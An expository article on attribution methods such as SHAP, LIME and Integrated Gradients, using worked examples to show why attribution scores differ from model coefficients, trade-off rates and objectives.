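# Attribution Scores as Explanations of Automated Decisions: Do They Show What a Model Weighs?

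## Attribution scores and the claim made for them

An attribution score is a number that assigns part of an automated decision system's output to one of the factors that went into it, such as an applicant's income or a patient's heart rate. Software computes a score for each factor, and the scores for a single decision together form a breakdown, usually shown as a ranked list or as percentages. Banks, hospitals and researchers rely on breakdowns because many of the models they use combine factors in ways that can't be described briefly.

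Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a typical case. A credit-risk model denies a loan to an applicant called Alice, and the explanation that comes with the denial puts three factors at the top: the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. Alice will probably conclude that the model cares most about how much she wants to borrow, and she may come back with a smaller request. A regulator reading the same list may conclude that the lender weighs the things a lender ought to weigh. Neither of them has seen the model. (When Hwang and colleagues ran the same software again on the same model and the same application, three other factors came out on top.)

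According to Hwang and colleagues, organisations use such lists to justify outcomes to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show that they comply with regulations. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 81% of the firms using AI used some method to explain their models. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which gives a general ranking of factors, and SHAP (64%), a family of methods that scores each factor's contribution to a prediction. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that AI use rose from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% of 196 respondents in the successor survey of October 2026, though the pool of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed.

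### A dispatch system

A hypothetical delivery company has a dispatch system that rates every available route from 0 to 100 on both safety (S) and efficiency (E). The system adds the two ratings and sends the driver along the route with the highest total. It picks a route with S = 85 and E = 75, a total of 160. A typical route has S = 50 and E = 60, a total of 110. The company's explanation software compares the two routes and displays "safety 70%, efficiency 30%". A customer who reads this will conclude that the system gives safety more than twice as much weight as efficiency.

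The model is the rule that turns factors into an output. In this example, it adds the factors, safety and efficiency, and the total is the output. Turning that output into an action is a separate step, the decision, which the dispatch system makes by comparing totals. Many other systems use a decision threshold, a fixed value at which the action changes. A hospital model described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses 31 clinical measures to compute a risk score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and alerts the patient's nurse and physician once the score reaches 65. Attribution methods ordinarily divide the output among the factors, so a breakdown for one of these patients would account for a score of 70, for example, but not for the hospital's choice of 65 as the threshold.

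### The Shapley value

The 70 and the 30 come from a formula in cooperative game theory, which studies how to split a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on this formula, treating factors as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

In words, the procedure runs as follows. Start with every factor missing, so that the output is simply the reference output. Bring the factors in one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when factor *i* arrives. Do the same for every possible order. The average of those changes is the Shapley value of factor *i*. In symbols, let *N* be the set of all *n* factors, let *A* be any subset that leaves out factor *i*, and let *v*(*A*) be the output when only the factors in *A* are present. Then

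$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change factor *i* makes when it joins the factors in *A*. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those factors come before *i*.

With two factors there are only two orders, and each counts for half. The dispatch example needs four outputs. With neither factor present the total is 110. With the chosen route's safety and typical efficiency it is 85 + 60 = 145, with typical safety and the chosen route's efficiency it is 50 + 75 = 125, and with both it is 160. So

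$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(145-110) + \tfrac{1}{2}(160-125) = 35$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(125-110) + \tfrac{1}{2}(160-145) = 15$$

Dividing each score by their sum, 50, gives 70% and 30%. Both orders give the same scores because this model only adds its factors together. For any such model with independent factors, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is to multiply a factor's coefficient by the difference between its value and its average. Both coefficients in the dispatch system are 1, so the percentages differ only because one of the route's ratings is further above its average than the other.

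When a score is negative, converting the scores to percentages requires a decision about how to treat the sign. If the chosen route had rated only 50 on efficiency, the scores would be +35 and −10, and dividing each by their sum would give 140% and −40%. Software that ignores the signs would display 78% and 22%, and the reader would not learn that efficiency had counted against the route.

### How four common methods obtain their scores

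Many attribution methods simulate the removal of a factor and measure what changes, though they differ a good deal in their mathematics. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods work this way, including SHAP, LIME and permutation tests. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where a circumstance is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

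SHAP breaks down a single output of a model, but to do so it needs outputs for partial sets of factors, and most models cannot run on an incomplete input. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial set as the expected output given the known factors. A common way to approximate this is to hold the known factors at their values in the case at hand, copy the missing ones from a sample of reference cases, run the model on each completed input and average the results. The choice of reference cases affects the scores. The computation needed for exact scores grows quickly with the number of factors. One of the credit data sets that Hwang and colleagues used has 16 factors, which means 32,768 subsets for each factor, so the software generally uses a sample of subsets and a sample of reference cases.

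LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the case as a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text. The algorithm switches off random selections of components and runs the original model on each altered version. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of components to the results, giving more influence to the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache receive scores in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue receives a score against it. LIME also explains only one decision, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a factor can matter near one case and hardly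 matter across the model as a whole, or the reverse.

For neural networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which also explains a single output. The method takes one reference input, for instance an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input. Along the way it records how steeply the output changes with each factor. A factor's score is the distance it has moved multiplied by its average slope:

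$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *x* is the actual input and *x′* the reference. It might seem simpler to take the slope at the actual input and stop there. Sundararajan and colleagues show the trouble with that using a one-factor model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the factor goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the factor would get no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Over the whole line from 0 to 2 the average slope is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 recovers the full rise of 1.

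Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one factor. An analyst shuffles that factor's values across a data set, so that each case receives a value from another case, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the expected error after shuffling divided by the expected error before. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the error stays the same. The method requires a record of correct answers, which for a dispatch system might be how the trips turned out, and it describes a whole model over many cases. Fisher and colleagues add that two models can be about equally accurate and rely on quite different factors, so a high value for one model need not hold for another.

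A score computed with the Shapley formula may concern one decision or many. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists SAGE, a method that applies the same formula to a model's error over a whole data set. Readers who see only the word "Shapley" can easily generalise from a breakdown of a single case. The morning after the first delivery, the dispatch system might choose a route with S = 60 and E = 90. Against the same typical route, the scores are 10 and 30, and the display changes to "safety 25%, efficiency 75%", although the system itself has not changed.

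### Scores that add up

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a property that does a lot to make a breakdown look like a complete account. Their scores sum to the difference between this output and a reference output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call the property completeness and define it as

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

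where *f*(*x*) is the output for the case at hand and the last term is the average output over the reference cases. In the dispatch example, 35 + 15 = 160 − 110. LIME's scores come from a fitted approximation and need not add up in this way, and the ratios that Fisher and colleagues compute have no total to add up to.

Completeness is useful. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a sanity check that a method has left nothing out, and they consider it especially desirable where people use the output as a quantity, as when a model sets an insurance premium from credit data. A customer can then see where every pound above the reference premium came from. Because the scores leave no remainder, it is natural to convert them into percentages. In the dispatch case, these percentages divide only the 50 points by which one route exceeds the typical route and leave out the typical route's own 110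 points, though they can look like shares of what the model weighs.

The requirement also fixes only the sum, so scores of 50 and 0 would satisfy it as well as 35 and 15 do. Lundberg and Lee add further conditions, including that a factor's score must not fall when the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that, for a given way of representing missing factors, only the Shapley value meets all their conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues started from other conditions, arrived at Integrated Gradients, and claimed that it is the only method that meets them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report later counterexamples to these claims and give four new sets of conditions that do single out the method.

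More than one method is complete, and complete methods can disagree even about a very simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues take one whose output is the lower of two numbers. The reference input is 0 and 0, the actual input is 1 and 3, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 100% of the rise to the first factor, because it stays the lower of the two along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one. The Shapley formula assigns 50% to each factor, because the output rises only once both have changed, and each is the second to change in one of the two possible orders. Both sets of scores add up to the full rise. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

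### From the breakdown to the objective

All the methods described so far compute scores by running the model or taking its slopes. A language model can also write figures that look like these scores. Suppose the delivery company has a chatbot choose a route and asks it what it weighed, and the chatbot writes "safety 70%, efficiency 30%". These figures are a self-report, text from the same system that made the choice. Nobody removed a factor or compared an output with a reference to get them, and they add up to 100 because percentages conventionally do. Separate tests are needed to find out whether they match what drove the choice.

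In either case the customer who reads "safety 70%" and concludes that the system puts safety first has taken several steps at once. Written out, the conclusion needs four premises:

1. The scores describe the model.
2. A factor's score tracks the weight the model gives to that factor.
3. Those weights reveal the objective the system pursues.
4. Whoever produced the breakdown did not shape it to suit themselves.

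The dispatch system may well put safety first even if one of them fails, but the attribution breakdown would then no longer be a reason to think so.

Some good cases support the claim that the scores describe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The scores revealed a real defect that the accuracy figure did not show. Other users rely on the scores for more than leads to investigate. In a clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, researchers took Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the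 survival measure. Bilodeau and colleagues reject that inference as a general rule. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes training a second model to guess people's protected group, such as their gender, from their attribution scores alone. If it guesses better than chance, Ferrara takes this as proof that the first model treats the groups differently, even where the rates of favourable outcomes are equal.

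Even scores that describe the model correctly may be a poor guide to how much weight it gives each factor. The dispatch system, for example, counts a point of safety and a point of efficiency equally. Even a heavy weight on safety would not establish what the objective is. A company that cares only about punctuality could have good reason to favour safe routes, because accidents cause delays.

The premise about the breakdown's producer concerns people's choices and incentives more than mathematics. Someone at the delivery company chose the method, the typical route and the number of factors to display, and could have compared several versions before publishing one. The company also gains if its customers and insurer read "safety 70%" as a statement of priorities.

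## Four meanings of "weight"

A customer who reads "safety 70%, efficiency 30%" as a statement of weight assumes that a factor's score tracks the weight the model gives it. Whether that is right depends on what "weight" means, and people use the word for at least four quantities. The original dispatch system makes them hard to tell apart because it counts both ratings equally. Suppose the company replaces its rule with

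$$f(S,E) = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,E$$

and that safety averages 90 and efficiency 50 across the reference routes. The system is rating a route with S = 91 and E = 80, whose total is 88.8.

The coefficient is the number by which the model multiplies a factor, here 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for efficiency. It is the same for every route. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, notes that decision theorists usually mean this number by a factor's importance in a linear model. His example is a student's average grade, in which the weight of each course is its number of credits. Many models have no such number. A neural network, for example, has no single coefficient for safety because it multiplies its inputs by many coefficients across its layers.

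The contribution is the part of one output that a method assigns to a factor. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute it. Främling calls it "influence" and argues that it occurs nowhere in the calculation of the average grade until someone chooses a group of students to compare with. A student's physics grade can then raise or lower the average relative to that group, by an amount that depends on both the grade and the credits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists "Compared to what?" among five questions that must be answered before a method's scores have a definite meaning.

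Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a factor moves slightly from its present value. In a linear model it equals the coefficient, and in other models it can vary from case to case. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes a model's sensitivity to an input word from the word's effect on a particular prediction. It points out that a model can be sensitive to an input that mattered little in a given case.

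*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which sensitivity and contribution rank two factors in opposite orders. An investor's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds almost ten times as much to the final capital if it goes into the second investment, and an investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs this sensitivity. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, and these contributions explain where the money came from. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

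The trade-off rate is how much of one factor the model gives up for one more unit of another. Decision analysts have long treated this as the way to express priorities among competing aims. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another. For a smooth model it is the ratio of two sensitivities:

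$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{\partial f/\partial S}{\partial f/\partial E} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

In the new dispatch system, one more point of safety makes up for four fewer points of efficiency. A route with S = 92 and E = 76 also has a total of 88.8, so the system ranks the two routes equally.

### Changing the units

If the company starts rating efficiency from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, its engineers have to raise the efficiency coefficient from 0.2 to 2 to keep choosing the same routes. The table below uses the shortcut of multiplying the coefficient by the factor's distance from its average to get the contribution.

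| Quantity | Efficiency rated 0 to 100 | Efficiency rated 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of efficiency | 0.2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to efficiency | 0.2 | 2 |
| Contribution of efficiency | 0.2 × (80 − 50) = 6 | 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 |
| Trade-off rate, in efficiency points per safety point | 4 | 0.4 |

Efficiency now has a larger coefficient than safety, 2 against 0.8, although the system treats every route exactly as before. Comparing coefficients therefore means little unless the reader knows the units. The trade-off rate also has a different number, but the exchange is the same because 0.4 points on the new scale equal 4 points on the old.

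The contribution stays at 6. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats this as a requirement for a good method, so temperature should get the same score whether a model takes it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the Shapley calculation meets the requirement when the reference case changes units too. The slope shrinks by the same factor as the distance grows, so their product stays the same.

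That condition can fail when the software uses zero as the reference for every factor. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data set codes men as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If it codes men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, the same man's gender gets a score of −10. Both versions produce the same output for everyone, but the zero reference means a man in the first and a woman in the second. When the reference is the average, the coding doesn't affect the score.

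The units of the output matter as well. If the engineers multiplied the whole rule by ten, every coefficient, sensitivity and contribution would be ten times as large. The trade-off rate would still be 4, and the system would make the same choices.

### Weight between competing factors

Safety and efficiency compete only when one route is safer and another is more efficient. If a route is better on both, any rule with positive coefficients will prefer it. When the two conflict, the new dispatch system picks the safer route if

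$$0.8 \times (\text{safety gained}) > 0.2 \times (\text{efficiency lost})$$

which is to say, if the loss of efficiency is less than four times the gain in safety. The averages of the reference routes play no part in this. They do enter each route's contributions, but they cancel as soon as one subtracts one route's contributions from another's. So a claim that the system puts safety ahead of efficiency is a claim about the trade-off rate.

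In the original example, the route behind the 70% figure scored higher than the typical route on both ratings, by 35 points on one and 15 on the other, so choosing it over the typical route required no trade-off. A rule that counted efficiency a hundred times as much as safety would also have ranked it higher.

The relative importance of safety and efficiency also depends on what a point of each rating stands for and how much routes differ, so a trade-off rate of 4 doesn't by itself make safety four times as important. Suppose every available route rates between 88 and 92 on safety and between 20 and 80 on efficiency. Going from the worst to the best rating adds 3.2 to the total for safety and 12 for efficiency. Efficiency will then decide most choices, even though the system would give up four points of it for one point of safety.

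Some decision analysts define weights by this kind of swing from worst to best, so a factor's weight should grow with its range. People asked directly how important a factor is tend not to answer that way. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which participants' stated importance weights did not change with the range of outcomes. A reader may therefore take a percentage labelled "importance" to mean something its author did not intend.

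### The linear case

For a linear model the relation between a SHAP score and a coefficient is exact, and the proof is short. Write the model as a constant β₀ plus each factor *x*ⱼ times its coefficient βⱼ. When only the factors in a set *A* are present, the expected output uses the actual values of those factors and the averages of the rest:

$$v(A) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in A} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin A} \beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

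Bringing in factor *i* replaces its average with its actual value and leaves every other term alone. The change is

$$v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) = \beta_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

The set *A* has dropped out of the right-hand side, so factor *i* makes the same change whenever it arrives. The Shapley value is an average of these identical changes:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

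Lundberg and Lee give this shortcut for independent factors and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) also assumes independence, because it lets the known factors affect the expected values of the missing ones. SHAP software that fills in missing factors without regard to the known ones gives the same formula even when the factors are correlated.

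A score is therefore a product of the model's coefficient and the distance between this case and the average case. For the route with S = 91 and E = 80,

$$\phi_S = 0.8 \times (91 - 90) = 0.8 \qquad \phi_E = 0.2 \times (80 - 50) = 6$$

The scores add up to 6.8, and safety accounts for 12% of that total. Safety's coefficient is four times that of efficiency, but its share is small because the route is barely safer than average and much more efficient.

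Now reverse the coefficients, so that the system gives up only a quarter of a point of efficiency for a point of safety. On a morning of road closures, the best route left has S = 60 and E = 52. The scores are

$$\phi_S = 0.2 \times (60 - 90) = -6 \qquad \phi_E = 0.8 \times (52 - 50) = 1.6$$

Software that ignores the signs divides 6 by 7.6 and displays safety as 79%. The percentage is this high because the route is much less safe than usual. The second system's trade-off rate is a sixteenth of the first system's, but a customer who compared the two displays would conclude that the second system treats safety as far more important.

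Both displays accurately show why a total differs from the average total. In the first case, 6 of the 6.8 extra points came from efficiency, which would be useful to a dispatcher who wanted to know what was unusual about the route. But a reader would be wrong to treat this breakdown as a property of the system.

A factor at its average scores zero, whatever its coefficient. In the example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the subject's height and weight equal the averages, so both score zero even though the model uses them. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) finds the same pattern with a related measure of influence and a model of survival on the *Titanic*. For one passenger, the family factors had a joint influence of 0.08 and the wealth factors 0.04. The paper attributes such small values to a general problem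 with measures of this kind, which give low scores to factors near the average even when they are important to the model.

The sign of a score is equally unreliable as a guide to the coefficient. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, point out that a factor with a positive coefficient has a negative score whenever its value is below average. They reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the underlying data from the scores. One of the main types of conclusion concerned the direction of an effect, for example that a factor with a positive score has a positive effect on the outcome. (Such conclusions also assume that the model has learned the data correctly, which is a separate problem.)

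### A factor with a veto

Some priorities aren't a matter of exchange at all. A company might decide that no route below a safety rating of 70 is acceptable, however efficient it is, and choose among the remaining routes on efficiency alone. Its model is

$$f(S,E) = \begin{cases} E & \text{if } S \ge 70 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Safety is a constraint here. No amount of efficiency can make up for safety below 70, and extra safety above 70 can't make up for any loss of efficiency. No single trade-off rate describes this rule, and its sensitivity to safety is zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps.

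Suppose 95% of the reference routes pass the threshold, efficiency averages 50, and the two ratings are independent. For the route with S = 91 and E = 80, the calculation needs four expected outputs:

- With neither factor known, 0.95 × 50 = 47.5.
- With safety known, the route is sure to pass, so the output is 50.
- With efficiency known, 0.95 × 80 = 76.
- With both known, 80.

Averaging over the two orders gives

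$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(50 - 47.5) + (80 - 76)\bigr] = 3.25$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(76 - 47.5) + (80 - 50)\bigr] = 29.25$$

The scores add up to 32.5, and safety accounts for 10% of that total. Safety can rule out any route, but its share is small because nearly every route passes the safety check, so learning that this one passed raises the expected output only slightly.

The breakdown of a route that fails on safety shows the veto plainly. With S = 60 and E = 80, the output is 0, the safety score is −61.75 and the efficiency score is +14.25. But the customer sees breakdowns only for the routes that the system chose, all of which passed. The +14.25 is also odd, because no efficiency rating could have changed the output once the route had failed on safety. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a factor irrelevant to a prediction can have a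 non-zero Shapley value, and can even outscore a relevant one.

Främling proposes a different measure, contextual importance, which handles the veto better. It varies one factor over its whole range, holding the others at their actual values, and measures how much of the model's possible output range this covers. For the route with S = 91 and E = 80, varying safety moves the output between 0 and 80, out of a possible 100, so safety has an importance of 0.8. Varying efficiency covers the full range, so its importance is 1. These figures aren't parts of a total, so they can't be read as shares of the decision, but they do show that safety could have changed the outcome greatly.

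### Factors that matter only together

Contributions are also problematic when the effect of one factor depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the company deducts 20 points from any route that is both icy and steep, and nothing from a route that is only one of these. If we start from a dry, flat reference route and add the two factors one at a time, the first changes nothing and the second takes off 20 points. Each factor is second in one of the two possible orders, so its score averages out to −10.

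A second system that deducts 10 points for ice and 10 for steepness would produce the same two scores. But if someone grits the road, the first system restores all 20 points, while the second restores only 10.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that Shapley values always split interactions in this way. Any model's output can be written as a sum of effects that belong to single factors, pairs, triples and so on. If *f*ᵢ is the effect of factor *i* alone, *f*ᵢⱼ the extra effect of a pair and *f*ᵢⱼₖ that of a triple, then

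$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Each factor gets half of the joint effect of every pair it belongs to and a third of the joint effect of every triple, so the scores of a single case don't show whether the factors acted separately or together. These shares can also cancel out. If a large van gains 6 points on wide roads and loses 6 under low bridges, the van's size gets a score of 3 − 3 = 0 on a route with both, although the system uses its size twice.

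Ancona and colleagues find a similar limit with a different test. They ask whether the scores of any group of factors add up to the change in the output when that group is removed. All five methods they compare pass this test for a linear model, but none passes it for every group size when the model is nonlinear. They explain that one number per factor is too few to represent the interactions. In the icy route example, the scores of the two factors correctly add up to −20, but the score for ice alone does not match the change in the output when only the ice is removed.

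### What percentages leave out

Converting scores into percentages discards information even when the scores are sound. Dropping the signs hides the fact that factors have opposite effects. In the example with the reversed coefficients, −6 for safety and +1.6 for efficiency became 79% and 21%. Keeping the signs and dividing by the sum of −4.4 doesn't help much, because it reverses them, giving 136% for safety and −36% for efficiency.

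Converting scores to percentages also hides their size. Scores of 35 and 15 produce the same percentages as scores of 0.35 and 0.15, though the second pair belongs to a route that hardly differs from the average. When two large scores almost cancel, such as +30 and −29, the percentages are 51% and 49% if the software ignores the signs, and 3,000% and −2,900% if it keeps them.

The way the software groups factors can change the result too. In the first worked example, safety had 0.8 points and efficiency 6, which made safety 12%. Suppose efficiency is the sum of two components, travel time and fuel use, which score +20 and −14. A display that lists them separately and ignores the signs divides safety's 0.8 points by 34.8 instead of 6.8, so safety falls to 2% even though the model, the route and the safety score are the same.

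Showing the signed scores in the output's own units, along with the reference total, avoids these losses. But these scores are still contributions, so a reader who wants coefficients has to get them some other way.

### Recovering coefficients from many cases

The coefficients can be recovered from attribution scores, at least for some models, and this is the best defence of reading weights from the scores. In the linear formula, a factor's score changes linearly with its value, so plotting the safety scores of many routes against their safety ratings gives a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. With the first rule, a route rated 91 has a safety score of 0.8 and a route rated 95 has a score of 4. The score rises by 3.2 over 4 points, so the slope is 0.8. The same plot for efficiency has a slope of 0.2, and dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives the trade-off rate of 4. The reference averages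 affect the height of each line but not its slope.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the result holds not only for linear models but for every additive model, meaning one that sums a separate curve for each factor, however irregular the curves are. The scores reproduce each curve, apart from a constant shift. The slope of a curve at any point is the model's sensitivity to that factor there, and the ratio of two factors' slopes is the trade-off rate between them. To test whether ordinary software reproduces the curves in practice, they trained an additive model on travel data from US census surveys and computed scores with Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values. For the factor they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its abrupt steps.

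If the model is linear and the analyst knows the factors' averages, a single case is enough to recover the coefficients. Dividing each score by the factor's distance from its average gives 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 for safety and 6 / 30 = 0.2 for efficiency. Ragodos and colleagues tested this correction on simulated loan applications. They generated the decisions from a known linear rule with ten factors, trained a neural network on them, and compared the SHAP rankings with the ranking of the true effects. The average rank correlation was close to 0 for the raw scores and about 0.6 after the division. For two related factors, whether the applicant was married and whether there was a cosigner, the corrected scores had the right sign less often than the raw ones. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the neural network, which may not have learned the rule that generated the data.

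A common summary of many cases averages a factor's scores without their signs and presents the result as the factor's overall importance. Averaging with the signs would give zero for every factor in a linear model. Främling questions whether measures of influence should be used to show overall importance at all. In a linear model, the unsigned average differs from the coefficient because it equals the coefficient multiplied by the factor's average distance from its mean. If safety ratings lie on average 2 points from their mean and efficiency ratings 20, the first dispatch rule gives averages of 1.6 and 4, so safety's share is 29%. That share reflects how much each factor moves the totals across the company's routes, and it depends on the routes as much as on the rule.

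The method works less well when factors interact. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) calls the linear model special because the same coefficients describe it near one case and across all cases. With interactions, a factor's score also depends on the other factors, so the points no longer fall on one curve. Bordt and von Luxburg found such a scatter for age in a model that classifies people's income by comparing them with similar people. Readers can at least see from the scatter that factors interact. Adding separate scores for pairs and larger groups of factors removes the scatter, but the explanation soon becomes unreadable. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups in all.

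A plot over many cases reveals the safety veto only if it includes routes that failed. With those routes included, the safety scores drop sharply at a rating of 70. If the company plots only the routes its drivers took, every safety score lies between 1.25 and 3.75, with no upward or downward trend as the rating increases, and an analyst would conclude that the system barely uses safety.

The choice of output can also bend the line. Many models that approve or refuse something first compute a sum of weighted factors, the log-odds, and convert it into a probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision of the same model. The plot gives the coefficients for the log-odds but generally not for the probability, because the conversion flattens out near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds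 from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. How much a factor adds to the probability therefore depends on the values of the other factors, which is an interaction. At any given point, though, the conversion scales the sensitivities to all factors by the same amount, so the trade-off rate is the same for the probability as for the log-odds.

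## What removing a factor means: reference cases and correlated inputs

A model cannot run with a factor missing, so an attribution method that removes safety has to substitute another safety rating, and the score measures the effect of that substitution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that the question of how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense once someone has specified what the input should have been instead. The score therefore depends on which cases the replacement comes from and, when factors are correlated, on whether the replacement has to be consistent with the factors that stay.

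### Reference cases

Take the rule 0.8 *S* + 0.2 *E* and the route with *S* = 91 and *E* = 80 again. Against reference routes that average 90 on safety and 50 on efficiency, safety scored 0.8 and efficiency 6, so safety's share was 12%. Now suppose an analyst compares the same route with the routes the system rejected that morning, which average 60 on safety and 75 on efficiency. Each score is still the coefficient times the distance from the reference average:

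$$\phi_S = 0.8 \times (91 - 60) = 24.8 \qquad \phi_E = 0.2 \times (80 - 75) = 1$$

Safety's share is now 96%, and both calculations are correct. The 12% comes from comparing this route with the company's average route, which it outscores mainly because it's unusually efficient. When the comparison is with the other routes available that morning, safety's share rises to 96% because this route was much safer than they were. A customer who wonders why the driver didn't take another road needs the 96% figure, but the display may well show the 12%.

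Other replacements are possible too. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent a missing factor. Two use a fixed value, either zero or the average. One draws any value in the allowed range with equal probability, three draw values from real data in different ways, and two use cases selected or constructed for the output they receive. Four such choices give these results for the same route and the same rule:

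| What replaces a missing rating | Average replacement for *S* and *E* | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 82% |
| Any rating from 0 to 100, all equally likely | 50 and 50 | 85% |
| Ratings from the usual reference routes | 90 and 50 | 12% |
| Ratings from the routes rejected that morning | 60 and 75 | 96% |

An analyst can get any share from 0 to 100% for this route by moving the reference average for safety or efficiency closer to the route's own rating, so a company could pick the comparison that suits it. Lenders have a similar choice. They can compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those close to the cut-off, and US credit rules accept both.

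Researchers have disagreed about whether this dependence is a defect. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* discusses a model that adds two factors, each either 1 or 2. The model treats the factors identically, but their scores can differ in a case where both are 2. If 90% of cases have a 2 on the first factor and 20% have a 2 on the second, the averages are 1.9 and 1.2, so the scores are 0.1 and 0.8. The paper counts this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues don't, because they think the factor further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Their view suits a reader who wants to know what is unusual about the case, but not one who wants to know how the model treats the two factors.

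### The same decision explained twice

Even after an analyst chooses a population of cases for comparison, the software usually takes only a sample from it. If one sample of reference routes averages 89.5 on safety and another averages 90.5, the attribution score for safety on the route above is 1.2 with the first and 0.4 with the second. If the efficiency score stays at 6, safety's share drops from 17% to 6%.

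Hwang and colleagues measured how much this kind of sampling changes real explanations. They kept a trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, each time drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases from the training data. They compared all ten pairs of runs for each case. The data sets covered German credit applications, diabetes, incomes in a US census survey, and serious delinquency among borrowers (Give Me Some Credit).

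With a neural network called FT-Transformer and random sampling, the leading factor differed in 4.4% of pairs of runs on the German credit data, 5.9% on the diabetes data and 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. For about two thirds of the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit, the leading factor varied across the five runs. In a separate test on heart-rhythm data with 278 factors, the top three differed in 78 to 84% of pairs.

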